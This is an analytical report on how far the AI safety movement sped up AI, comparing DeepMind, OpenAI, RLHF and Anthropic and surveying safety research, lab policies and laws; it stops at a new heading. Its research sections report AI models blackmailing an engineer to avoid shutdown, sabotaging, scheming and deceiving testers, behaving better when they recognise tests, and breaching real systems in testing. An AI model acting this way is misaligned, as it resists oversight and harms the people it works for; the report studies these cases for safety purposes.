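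AI Impacts suggests several reasons such jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and skilled workers move elsewhere in the meantime. The technology's suppliers may also slow down. AI developers are among the main buyers of advanced chips, so a pause in AI would probably slow progress in chips.

These reasons apply better to a long ban than to the cases Christiano had in mind. Without ChatGPT, GPT-4 would probably soon have caught the public's attention, so some of the delay would have disappeared within months. Without the excitement over ChatGPT, however, Nvidia would probably have sold fewer AI chips, leaving less unused computing power to exploit later. Overhang probably cancels part of a delay, but there is no good evidence that it usually cancels most of it.

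### Is time worth more near the end?

Christiano also expects most useful safety work to happen when models are close to being dangerous, because researchers can then study deception and similar problems in systems that show them. If he is right, a year lost in 2016 matters much less than a year lost just before AI becomes able to take over.

In Bostrom's rough timetable, safety improves at a moderate pace before AGI exists, because researchers have to guess what it will be like. Once they have it, they can test the real system and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means hurrying towards AGI and then pausing briefly before releasing it widely. Amodei has acted in roughly that order, building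 at the frontier for years before asking the industry to slow down in 2026.

One participant in an online debate about slowing AI argued that if speeding up AI takes away a year now but slows progress by half a year later, and late years are twice as useful as early ones, the two effects cancel. They also thought the world would have been better off if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, because labs would have used up the easy improvements by now and people would have had longer to prepare. On this view, faster progress only became harmful around the time of GPT-3, and DeepMind's early effect on AI's arrival date might have been good.

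That conclusion depends on progress slowing once the easy improvements are gone. So far, early successes have mostly attracted more money and people, and since 2025 AI has helped build newer AI systems.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that time matters even if AI does most of the alignment research, because the AI needs time to do it. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues that AI will probably be better at improving capabilities than safety, because progress on capabilities is easier to measure. It also argues that a late pause would be hard to enforce if one person in a garage could do work that once took a team of PhDs.

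Saving all restraint for the end is also risky because perhaps nobody will know when the end is near. Grace's *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026) argues that the world can't stop as soon as danger becomes obvious, and that pausing once would make it easier to pause again. One reader who disagreed compared an early pause to the Covid restrictions, which may have made people less willing to accept such measures again. Another thought an early pause was as likely to hurt the chances of a later one as to help them.

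*Slowing AI*, an essay on the same choice, suggests that laws slowing AI now would mostly make similar laws more likely later. A lab, by contrast, can use up its lead only once. Bostrom considers a leader using its lead to take extra precautions one of the more attractive kinds of pause, because it needs no new authority and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. He also notes that the leading developers are now only a few months apart.

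A fiercer race can do more harm than an earlier arrival. Suppose a month near the end is worth two early months. Bringing AI forward by a year in 2020 would then have taken away 12 early months. Shrinking the leader's final lead from two years to three months would take away up to 21 late months, equal to 42 early ones. The loss would be smaller if the leader would have wasted the longer lead or kept racing anyway.

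### Does it matter who is ahead?

Scott Alexander once asked readers whether they would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. The dates were made up, but the question shows why someone might accept an earlier arrival to get a more careful leader. Four extra years may not help much if the company that builds superintelligence first ignores the safety research done in that time.

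A careful leader is only useful if it knows how to make its AI safe and has a big enough lead to do so. Grace thinks that if nobody is close to solving alignment, helping the more careful team win may be futile. She also built a model in which a careful developer does better by giving up the race. In one version, an unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival spends nothing on safety, and half the benefit of the careful developer's safety work reaches the rival. The careful developer's best choice is then to put everything into safety and be certain to lose, because a safer AI built by the rival is better than an unsafe AI it builds itself.

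Her numbers are invented, and the result depends on rivals using the research. They often do when it improves their products, as with RLHF, but they have less reason to copy safety work that only costs them money.

The leader's motives matter too. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. The model also implied that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. A chief executive hoping to live for centuries might launch a system that someone concerned about future generations would hold back.

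A democracy's lead is most valuable if people can control AI. Elections, courts and a free press give citizens some chance of stopping a government or company that uses an obedient superintelligence against them, but they offer much less protection against an AI that obeys nobody. Grace suspects that if developers succeed at alignment, people in any country would have a similar chance of using superintelligence to create a good world. Friends of hers reply that a foolish government might impose its present values permanently. Even in a democracy, the leading lab is a private company, and voters have little say in what it builds.

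Letting anyone get far ahead is also dangerous. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind "AI 2027", proposed in July that the world delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries. The race model suggests that more teams would normally be more dangerous, so the proposal makes most sense if someone can enforce the delay.

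Outsiders can only partly tell how careful a leading lab will be. They can check whether it publishes its test results, lets independent experts examine its models, and holds back products it could sell. Promises from a lab that is behind deserve less weight, because it has no lead to give up. Anthropic has withheld valuable models, but it has dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Nobody can know whether Anthropic would give up first place to prevent a disaster until it has to choose.

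### How the main cases compare

| | Earlier arrival | Fiercer race | Change of leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Less than two years, long ago | Little at first, but it provoked the founding of OpenAI | Gave Google an early lead in AGI research |
| OpenAI | About a year, mainly through GPT-3 | Serious | Took the lead in language models from Google |
| RLHF | Small | Serious, if ChatGPT depended on it | Helped OpenAI get ahead with the public |
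| Anthropic | Possibly a delay at first, then several months sooner | Serious | Had overtaken OpenAI by late 2026 |

DeepMind looks fairly harmless if losing time in the early years matters little, but worse if early progress speeds up later progress. Few competitors were openly trying to build AGI in 2010, so its founding hardly created a race. Its sale to Google put a leading AGI group and a large supply of computing power under one owner, which is relatively safe under the race model. But the sale also alarmed Musk and Altman, leading them to start a rival.

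OpenAI does badly on both speed and competition. It was the first major lab founded largely to stop another from reaching AGI first, so it added hostility to the race as well as another team. Its best defence is that it kept Google from having so much power to itself. But OpenAI was a safer leader only if it was more careful than Google, which had been more cautious about releasing chatbots.

RLHF shows how much the measures can differ. It probably changed the date of AGI very little, but it partly caused the rush that followed ChatGPT if OpenAI would otherwise have waited or released something less popular. RLHF also made models easier to direct, an effect that isn't in any column of the table.

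Anthropic's founding in 2021 added a strong competitor, even if the split briefly slowed OpenAI. If Anthropic's coding agents have since sped up AI development by some months, that probably matters more than the earlier delay. Anthropic's main defence is that it would be a more careful leader than OpenAI or Google. But with rivals only a few months behind, even a very careful Anthropic could not pause for long without losing the lead, and competition from Anthropic is one reason leads are now so short.

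## How large was the acceleration, by the estimates of those involved?

The published estimates run from a few days to about four months, but they cover only one researcher's work and one product launch. Nobody involved seems to have published a figure for a whole lab, let alone for the AI safety movement. Most people who have admitted to bigger effects, or credited others with them, have given no numbers.

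### What people have admitted

The best-known statement came from Sam Altman. On 3 February 2023, nine weeks after ChatGPT's launch, he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). He said Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find money when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". Altman added that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize.

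*How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) and The Spectator's *The end is nigh* both support the claim about DeepMind. Only Altman knows what persuaded him to start OpenAI, though his 2015 emails to Musk are mostly about Google and hiring. Yudkowsky's influence may also have reached him indirectly through Thiel, since Hagey describes the two men discussing DeepMind's progress. "More than anyone else" is hard to believe, because Yudkowsky didn't invent the transformer, design the chips or pay for the computers. Altman also didn't say how many months of acceleration he had in mind.

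Altman may not have meant the post entirely seriously. Two months earlier, Yudkowsky had publicly blamed people like Altman for humanity's approaching end, and *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggests that the post could be read as trolling. Altman wanted AGI built, so the post was praise coming from him, but to Yudkowsky it was about the worst thing anyone could say of his career.

Hagey notes that Yudkowsky once wanted to bring about superhuman AI faster, before he came to fear it. But in his best-known remarks about OpenAI, he blames other people. On a podcast in early 2023, he recalled crying alone late at night after the company was founded and thinking, "We will not rise above." In 2021 he had written that researchers were beginning to cooperate until Musk wrecked it by launching OpenAI, and that nothing else Musk did could make up for this. Both remarks are about competition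 more than the timing of AI, and in neither does he say that his own work helped cause that competition.

People sometimes attribute a fuller admission to Yudkowsky. One participant in an online discussion wrote that, by his own admission, he had mainly got people interested in AI, helped bring about DeepMind and OpenAI, and made things dramatically worse by his own standards. Someone replied that they only vaguely remembered him saying anything like that, and that he would be wrong if he had. Ten years earlier, this person had expected AGI to come from finance or from a technology giant that didn't care about the danger, so they considered DeepMind and OpenAI a clear improvement. That argument is about who leads AI development, and it is weaker than it sounds because one technology giant owns DeepMind and another supplied most of OpenAI's early computing power.

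Tallinn has been more open about his doubts. In an April 2023 interview with Semafor, he praised Anthropic for caring more about safety than other companies, but said that founding it was also a form of proliferation. He wasn't sure anyone should be doing such dangerous work. He was conceding that his investment might have added a competitor, which is compatible with his argument that venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic anyway.

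### Christiano's few days

Christiano is unusual in having put a number on his own effect. Long after publishing his 2023 defence of RLHF, he added the estimate in a footnote because people had interpreted the essay in very different ways. He guessed that he was one of the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, but not one of the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by "a few tenths of a percent" over those years and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He was counting his work on RLHF and on training early language models, but not what the rest of OpenAI did.

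The four years from 2017 to 2020 contain 1,461 days, and 0.3% of that is 4.4 days. The gain would be about three days at 0.2% and about a week at 0.5%.

Christiano called these wild guesses, but they are at least consistent with each other. If each of the top hundred people had sped up progress by 0.3%, together they would account for about 30% of it, with the rest coming from better chips and thousands of other researchers. If he had claimed 3%, a hundred people like him would account for three times as much progress as there was.

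Like other defenders of safety research, Christiano expects the acceleration it caused to be small, because safety researchers are few and each extra person in a field contributes less than the one before. A critic objected that capabilities are far easier to advance than alignment. Christiano answered that this helps everyone who works on capabilities, so it doesn't change the share that comes from safety researchers. His answer is good for the average safety researcher but weaker for Christiano himself, who by his own guess was far from average.

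He wrote that a few tenths of a percent was in some sense a big acceleration for one person to cause. But he doubted that a public awakening like the one ChatGPT caused did much harm by coming a week earlier, because few people were working to reduce the danger in 2018 and they could do very little in a week.

### What ChatGPT's launch was worth

In the discussion under Christiano's essay, Oliver Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, and he credited RLHF with at least half of that. He raised his estimate by half after reading how fast ChatGPT had gained users.

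Christiano found $10 billion "totally unreasonable". He doubted that the launch had raised even OpenAI's valuation by that much, and valuation is much easier to increase than investment. The two were counting different things. Habryka meant all spending on AI in 2023, including internal spending at companies like Google and Microsoft, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion. He thought this total could easily vary by half from year to year, and that about half of the variation depended on which products took off. By these estimates, successful products accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT, by far the most successful, would have to account for only 8% to 20% of that to have added $10 billion.

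Another participant thought Habryka's total was much too high. If four large companies each invested $50 billion, paid their AI staff an average of $300,000, and spent twice as much on equipment as on pay, each would need about 55,000 AI staff. Their entire workforces were only about 100,000 to 200,000. This person guessed that the major companies would together invest closer to $50 billion. The percentage might not change much with a smaller total. If the $10 billion stayed fixed, it would be a much larger share of AI spending, but Habryka had justified it by working down from the large total, so it would have to shrink too.

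Once Christiano understood how broadly Habryka was counting, he accepted that ChatGPT might have raised investment by 2% to 5%. He guessed that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

Most of the gap comes from one assumption. Habryka thought the money that ChatGPT attracted would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending, so he guessed that each dollar would do three to five times as much to speed it up. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose AGI arrives when yearly investment reaches a certain level, and that investment multiplies by G every year. If something permanently raises investment by a share x, AGI arrives earlier by

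ln(1 + x) / ln(G) years

If investment doubles every year, an extra 2% to 5% puts it 10 to 26 days ahead, close to Christiano's estimate. With Habryka's multiplier, the $10 billion counts as $30 billion to $50 billion, or 6% to 25% of the total, and the lead grows to 4 to 17 weeks. Slower growth also lengthens the lead, because the same difference takes longer to make up. At 30% growth a year, even the original 2% to 5% would put investment about 4 to 10 weeks ahead.

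Habryka had a second reason for his higher figure, a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race enormously. But if GPT-4 would have started the boom anyway, as Christiano thought, the absence of ChatGPT could hardly have delayed AGI by more than the 15 weeks between the two releases, and the delay would have been shorter if researchers had made progress in the meantime. Habryka's upper figure is therefore plausible only if almost all progress depended on the boom, or if GPT-4 would have attracted much less attention by itself. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks looks closer to the truth for the launch alone.

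After ChatGPT launched, rivals rushed out their own chatbots and investors put billions into new labs. In principle, a launch can also slow rivals down. Altman expected something like this in October 2022, when he emailed OpenAI's board about a step the company was considering. In the passage Willison quotes, he wrote that the step would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funded. If ChatGPT had had that effect, it might not have sped up AI at all.

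Both men's estimates, given in weeks, leave out some of Habryka's concerns. He was more worried about the number of companies entering the field, and he thought Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the existing labs and would make AI harder to regulate. Another participant expected them to make regulation easier, because very large companies can afford to comply with rules that hold back smaller competitors.

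### When the claims add up to too much

Christiano had a broader objection to estimates like Habryka's. He asked how much influence would be left for OpenAI's existence, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the surprising success of transformers, and GPT-3. He wrote that the sources of variation had to add up to 100%, "not 100000%". If each factor got as much credit as an enthusiast would give it, the total would far exceed the actual change in AI investment.

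Estimates of how much each contribution sped up AI can add up to more than the total acceleration, even if every estimate is correct. Suppose OpenAI got a year ahead with GPT-3, and would have had no lead if any one of four things had been missing: Musk's early money, Sutskever, Amodei's group or Microsoft's computers. Each of the four can then be credited with speeding up AI by a year, which adds up to four years. But removing all four would have delayed AI by only one year.

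Christiano later corrected himself in Habryka's favour. The effects of independent influences don't have to add up to the total, because some push investment up while others push it down. Instead, the squares of the effects add up. If 100 independent things each typically move investment up or down by $10 billion, together they typically move it by $100 billion, not $1,000 billion. So a $10 billion effect from ChatGPT can be compatible with many other effects of the same size.

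Each of these labs, however, helped lead to the next. Adding up the losses of time suggested earlier for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would imply that the movement brought AGI forward by more than three years, but that sum counts some of the same time twice, because DeepMind's effect includes part of OpenAI's.

Adding up individual estimates can also give too small a total, when members of the movement each assume that another member would have done their work in their absence. Imagining the whole movement removed at once avoids both mistakes. But that is much harder to picture than one missing researcher or one cancelled launch, which may be why nobody involved has put a number on it.

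### How days become a year

Christiano's estimate of a few days could be right even if the movement sped up AI by a year. The table shows how the estimated acceleration depends on what is removed from history and what happens afterwards. The first three rows are guesses by the people involved, and the rest are illustrations.

| What is taken away | Assumption | Delay to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work, 2017–2020 | His guess, taken as 0.3% | 4 days |
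| ChatGPT's launch | Christiano's guess | 1 to 4 weeks |
| ChatGPT's launch | Habryka's guess | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Thirty people with Christiano's effect | Their effects add up | 4 months |
| OpenAI's lead with GPT-3 | AI makes up half to two thirds of the lost time | 4 to 6 months |
| OpenAI's lead with GPT-3 | AI makes up none of it | 1 year |

The fourth row multiplies 0.3% by thirty, which gives 9%, or about four months over the four years. Thirty is an invented number. The real total would be smaller if some of these people did work the others would have done without them, and larger if they depended on one another.

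The size of the estimate depends most on whether it includes OpenAI as a whole. Christiano's guess covers only his own work there and assumes the lab would have existed anyway. Removing the whole lab also removes its money, its computers and GPT-3, and nobody else was likely to build a comparable model for about a year.

Some of that year might not have lasted. When Patel interviewed him in 2023, Christiano guessed that if the world slowed AI by a year then, half to two thirds of the delay would later be lost as developers found the easy improvements they had not yet made. By the same reasoning, a year gained early on would leave AI only four to six months ahead by the end, and his own four days would shrink to about two.

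If the speed of AI development depends only on how far it has already got, a head start stays the same length, even if success attracts money and money brings more success. A world that is four days ahead in 2020 goes through all the same events four days early, including the investment booms and the arrival of AGI.

The gain increases only if an early success makes the field grow faster than it otherwise would have at the same stage. Suppose spending would have doubled every year for five years, reaching 32 times its starting level. If a striking result makes spending grow 2.2-fold each year instead, it reaches that level in about four years and five months, a gain of seven months. GPT-3 and ChatGPT may have had an effect like this, since both persuaded people who had not planned to spend on AI to do so. The effect would be hard to distinguish from what investors would have done once somebody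 else's model impressed them.

Even a total acceleration of a year wouldn't settle whether the movement did harm. Christiano argued to Patel that if faster AI were bad only because it left less time for alignment, alignment research could never do more harm than good by speeding AI up. That is true only if the research achieves more than everyone else could have in the lost time. RLHF has to be worth a few days of the whole field's alignment work, which seems an easy requirement to meet. If training GPT-3 sped up AI by a year, its defenders have to show that it did more for alignment than a year of everyone's research.

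### Shorter forecasts

In the 2023 interview, Christiano gave a 15% chance of extremely powerful AI by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Patel (2026) interviewed him again in November 2026 for *Paul Christiano*. Christiano had joined OpenAI's board by then but was speaking for himself. He saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if the labs did not slow down, and he put the risk of an AI takeover over the same year at around 10%. He wanted the labs to stop improving their algorithms until they could keep their models from being stolen.

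Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing, and that AI had advanced faster than even the people who expected rapid progress had predicted. When the best-informed forecasts can move by years in so short a time, nobody can check an effect of days or weeks by comparing AGI's arrival date with the date people once expected, so the estimates are only as good as the reasoning behind them.

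Under the new forecast, a few weeks are also a larger share of the time remaining. Four weeks is 0.4% of twenty years but 8% of one year. When Christiano and Habryka compared their estimates in early 2023, they were arguing over what then looked like a tiny part of the time left. If superintelligence does arrive by the end of 2027, Habryka's 16 weeks would be longer than most labs now take between major models.

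## What did the movement contribute to safety research, norms and law?

The AI safety movement contributed most to research and testing. Its members developed many of the methods that labs use to find and correct bad behaviour in their models, and did much of the early outside testing for dangerous abilities. They also contributed to AI law, as did consumer groups, legislators and alarm over some products. Companies had commercial reasons to do part of this work anyway, so the movement deserves less credit for what others would have done without it, and the same applies to its blame for accelerating AI development.

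### Teaching Claude not to blackmail

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave AI models from several companies access to the email of a fictional organisation. In one scenario, the emails showed that an engineer was about to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose him.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic tried to stop this. They think the main cause was that nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of conversations without software tools, so in an unfamiliar situation Claude fell back on what it had learned from stories about AI. Claude misbehaved more often when the test gave the AI a different name.

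The researchers first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons. The team then tried conversations in which a person faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader set of checks.

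In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues warn that they can't rule out dangerous behaviour that their tests miss, and that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Both warnings were reasonable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude models gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that summer, despite the training that had stopped Claude from blackmailing fictional engineers. The testers had deliberately switched off the safeguards against hacking, and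 poor security was partly to blame. But Anthropic also blamed two faults in the models' alignment, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was more pessimistic about such training in December, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the blackmail results. Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods carried over to new situations much better than others, but their first attempt shows how easily training can fail to carry over.

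### Looking inside the models

A model can also score well because it recognises a test. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, gave an example in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, partly because it recognised that the situations were artificial. Anthropic's researchers found this out by suppressing the internal activity that represented this recognition, which made the model behave worse.

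Anthropic now runs production monitors that build on interpretability research. Its staff use tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, so they can look for bad intentions the model hasn't written down. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

The need for them is growing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Readable reasoning, one of the two benefits that Sam Marks credited to safety researchers, may not last.

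Interpretability research has so far been useful but has not achieved what its founders wanted. Anthropic's team originally hoped to explain fully how a neural network works, but has moved most of its effort to problems where it can help within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

### Would companies have done the research anyway?

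By 2025 Anthropic would have wanted to stop the blackmail even if nobody there had feared extinction, because few businesses would let an AI agent read their email if it might threaten their staff. Without the movement, companies might have learned about the problem from a customer's complaint. Anthropic's researchers went looking for it because writers in the movement had argued for years that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to resist being switched off. The researchers probably found and reduced the problem a year or two earlier than a company with only commercial motives would have. That head start was useful but temporary, like OpenAI's with GPT-3.

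The same is true of the principles themselves. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has two lead authors, Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, and also names Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky as authors. All five belong to the movement if safety-minded lab staff count. OpenAI published a description of how its models should behave in 2024, and any company selling a chatbot needs something similar, at least to settle what it should refuse. But a company with no worries about AGI would have had less reason to include a long explanation of why an AI should accept human oversight.

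The movement's contribution to interpretability was harder to replace. Academics were also studying neural networks, but when Olah began in the mid-2010s there was little commercial demand for the detailed explanations he wanted. If researchers eventually use his work to detect deception by a model that other tests miss, the movement will deserve much of the credit.

AI agents may soon make some safety researchers easier to replace. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a smaller model. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help. A lab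 with no safety researchers could use agents like these, if it chose to pay for them. But the experiment covered only faults that existing tests can measure, and someone still has to identify the others.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic describes most current models as "pretty well aligned" and thinks that choosing between the considered values of Claude 3 Opus and those of an average person would be a close call. He is still very worried about future models. The movement can therefore claim some credit for the good behaviour of today's AI, but it hasn't solved the problem it set out to solve.

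### How well have labs kept their promises?

A frontier safety policy sets out which dangerous capabilities a lab will test for and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. METR, then part of an alignment nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, developed the idea and promoted it in 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies by May 2024.

Governments then spread the idea to companies with few ties to the movement. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta and Samsung, promised to publish policies by February 2025 and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. Several missed the deadline, but by late 2025 METR counted twelve companies with policies. Amazon and Meta would probably have tested their models for bias and offensive language anyway, but they would have been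 much less likely to publish rules about biological weapons so soon.

The policies have changed what labs do. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each released models without being able to rule out that they could help a novice make a biological weapon. Both companies added the safeguards their policies required, including filters that block dangerous answers. Such filters cost money to run and sometimes annoy biologists by blocking harmless questions, so a company interested only in sales might have waited to add them.

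Other promises have fared worse. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish a safety report, and sixty British politicians later accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI said it could relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause from its 2026 policy.

Anthropic has kept some of the smaller promises that replaced an earlier, larger one. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set a goal in February of building a system that could match all the outsiders in its reward programme combined at finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It met the goal in October, nearly three months early. The work was difficult and useful, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result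 itself, and the goal did not require it to delay a model. Labs have mostly rewritten the promises that might have forced them to stop development and kept the others.

### Outside testers

In early 2023 METR, then under a different name, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and gather money and resources without help. It concluded that GPT-4 could not, although OpenAI hadn't given it the final version of the model. Software companies already hired outsiders to look for security flaws, but few people outside the movement would have thought to test a model for these abilities.

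Outside testers have sometimes found serious problems before release. In 2025 Apollo Research, a London group that studies deception by AI, advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because the model schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic trained the model further and released a version that it said behaved much better. It also published the advice, which it could have ignored.

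Testing can also cause accidents. Three of the 2026 incidents involving Claude happened because a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. In another, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The public learned of that incident from the institute rather than from Anthropic, which has since planned an independent review with METR. A lab without outside testers might have had fewer such accidents, but its customers might have been the first to discover how its models behaved.

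### Government institutes

The movement's 2023 statement on extinction risk made it easier for politicians to discuss the subject without sounding foolish. The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, but most of its authority came from academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and from the heads of the labs. Official interest predated the statement. The British government had announced a £100 million AI taskforce a month earlier, after ChatGPT had made AI front-page news.

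The taskforce became the world's first AI safety institute that November, and the United States announced its own at about the same time. People from the movement then strongly influenced what the institutes studied. Geoffrey Irving became chief scientist of the British institute, and Christiano became head of AI safety at the American one. By May 2024, according to Frazier, officials in the United States, Britain, the European Union and, to a lesser extent, Japan had voiced worries that originated in the movement. Governments would probably have hired AI specialists without the movement, if only to protect their computers, but fewer of those specialists would have studied whether people could lose control of AI.

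Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reported that a June order asked companies to give the American government up to 30 days to assess their best models before release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was alarmingly good at finding security flaws, probably did more to bring about the order than years of lobbying. The movement had warned that such models would come, and some of its members had founded Anthropic.

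The process was voluntary, and in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had finished its rules for testing models in August but hadn't published them. The institute's independence was also in doubt. Officials at the institute, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). An institute that answers to politicians may find it harder to criticise a company they favour.

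At the end of September the White House also announced an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them. On 3 December the two sides agreed that the labs would hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also accepted January dates for control standards and reviews by their boards (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). The accord isn't binding, but the White House now expected the whole industry to use outside auditors, a practice that had been a small nonprofit's experiment three years earlier.

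### State and European laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a frontier safety policy and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers. A developer can change its policy but must explain the change publicly, and it can be fined up to $1 million for violating the policy.

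The movement's lobbyists had first backed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety tests and made it easier to sue developers after a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and their report favoured transparency. The new bill's sponsors included the Secure AI Project, which came out of the movement, and a group better known for campaigning on economic policy.

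New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says Anthropic helped pass both laws and a third in Illinois. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only three weeks before Newsom signed it, so it can't claim to have originated the law, though a leading lab's support probably made his decision easier. Amodei says Anthropic asked only for transparency at first because nobody yet knew exactly what form the dangers would take, and badly aimed rules might have achieved little. He now wants mandatory tests like those for aircraft, and wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models.

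The movement added catastrophic risk to the harms that American state laws on AI address, and it provided the model for the policies that companies must now publish. States would still have regulated AI without the movement, to deal with harms that voters already knew about. Colorado passed a law in 2024 to stop AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending, and other states have restricted faked images and chatbots for children.

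In Europe the movement joined a process that others had begun. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, the draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-3. The Future of Life Institute argued for adding them, and ChatGPT later made the gap obvious. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply with the resulting rules. Bengio helped lead the drafting of its safety chapter, which asks developers of the most powerful models to assess risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, and in many cases to bring in outside evaluators. Other parts of the code cover copyright and technical documentation, which mattered more to publishers and smaller companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Without the movement, Europe would still have had an AI law, and after ChatGPT that law would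 probably have covered chatbots, but the code might not have addressed loss of control.

### Bills before Congress

By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

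| Bill | Main sponsor | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before releasing a model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and liability for harm that models do to others |

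Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, partly because it also covers the pace of development. It was the only one with a Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to begin, which is a long time when labs release new models every few months.

The FRONTIER Act shows how quickly opinion moved. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original July version, which two Republicans introduced with Trahan as a co-sponsor. It aimed partly to avoid a patchwork of state laws. By December, none of the three bills would override stronger state laws, but the original bill's Republican sponsor had not signed on to Trahan's new version.

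The movement had already worked out what evaluators could test and what a regulator would need to know. Consumer and family groups added political support, and the summer's hacking incidents gave legislators a reason to act. None of the bills has passed yet, so at the federal level the movement has only improved the proposals.

### Did safety work make dangerous products acceptable?

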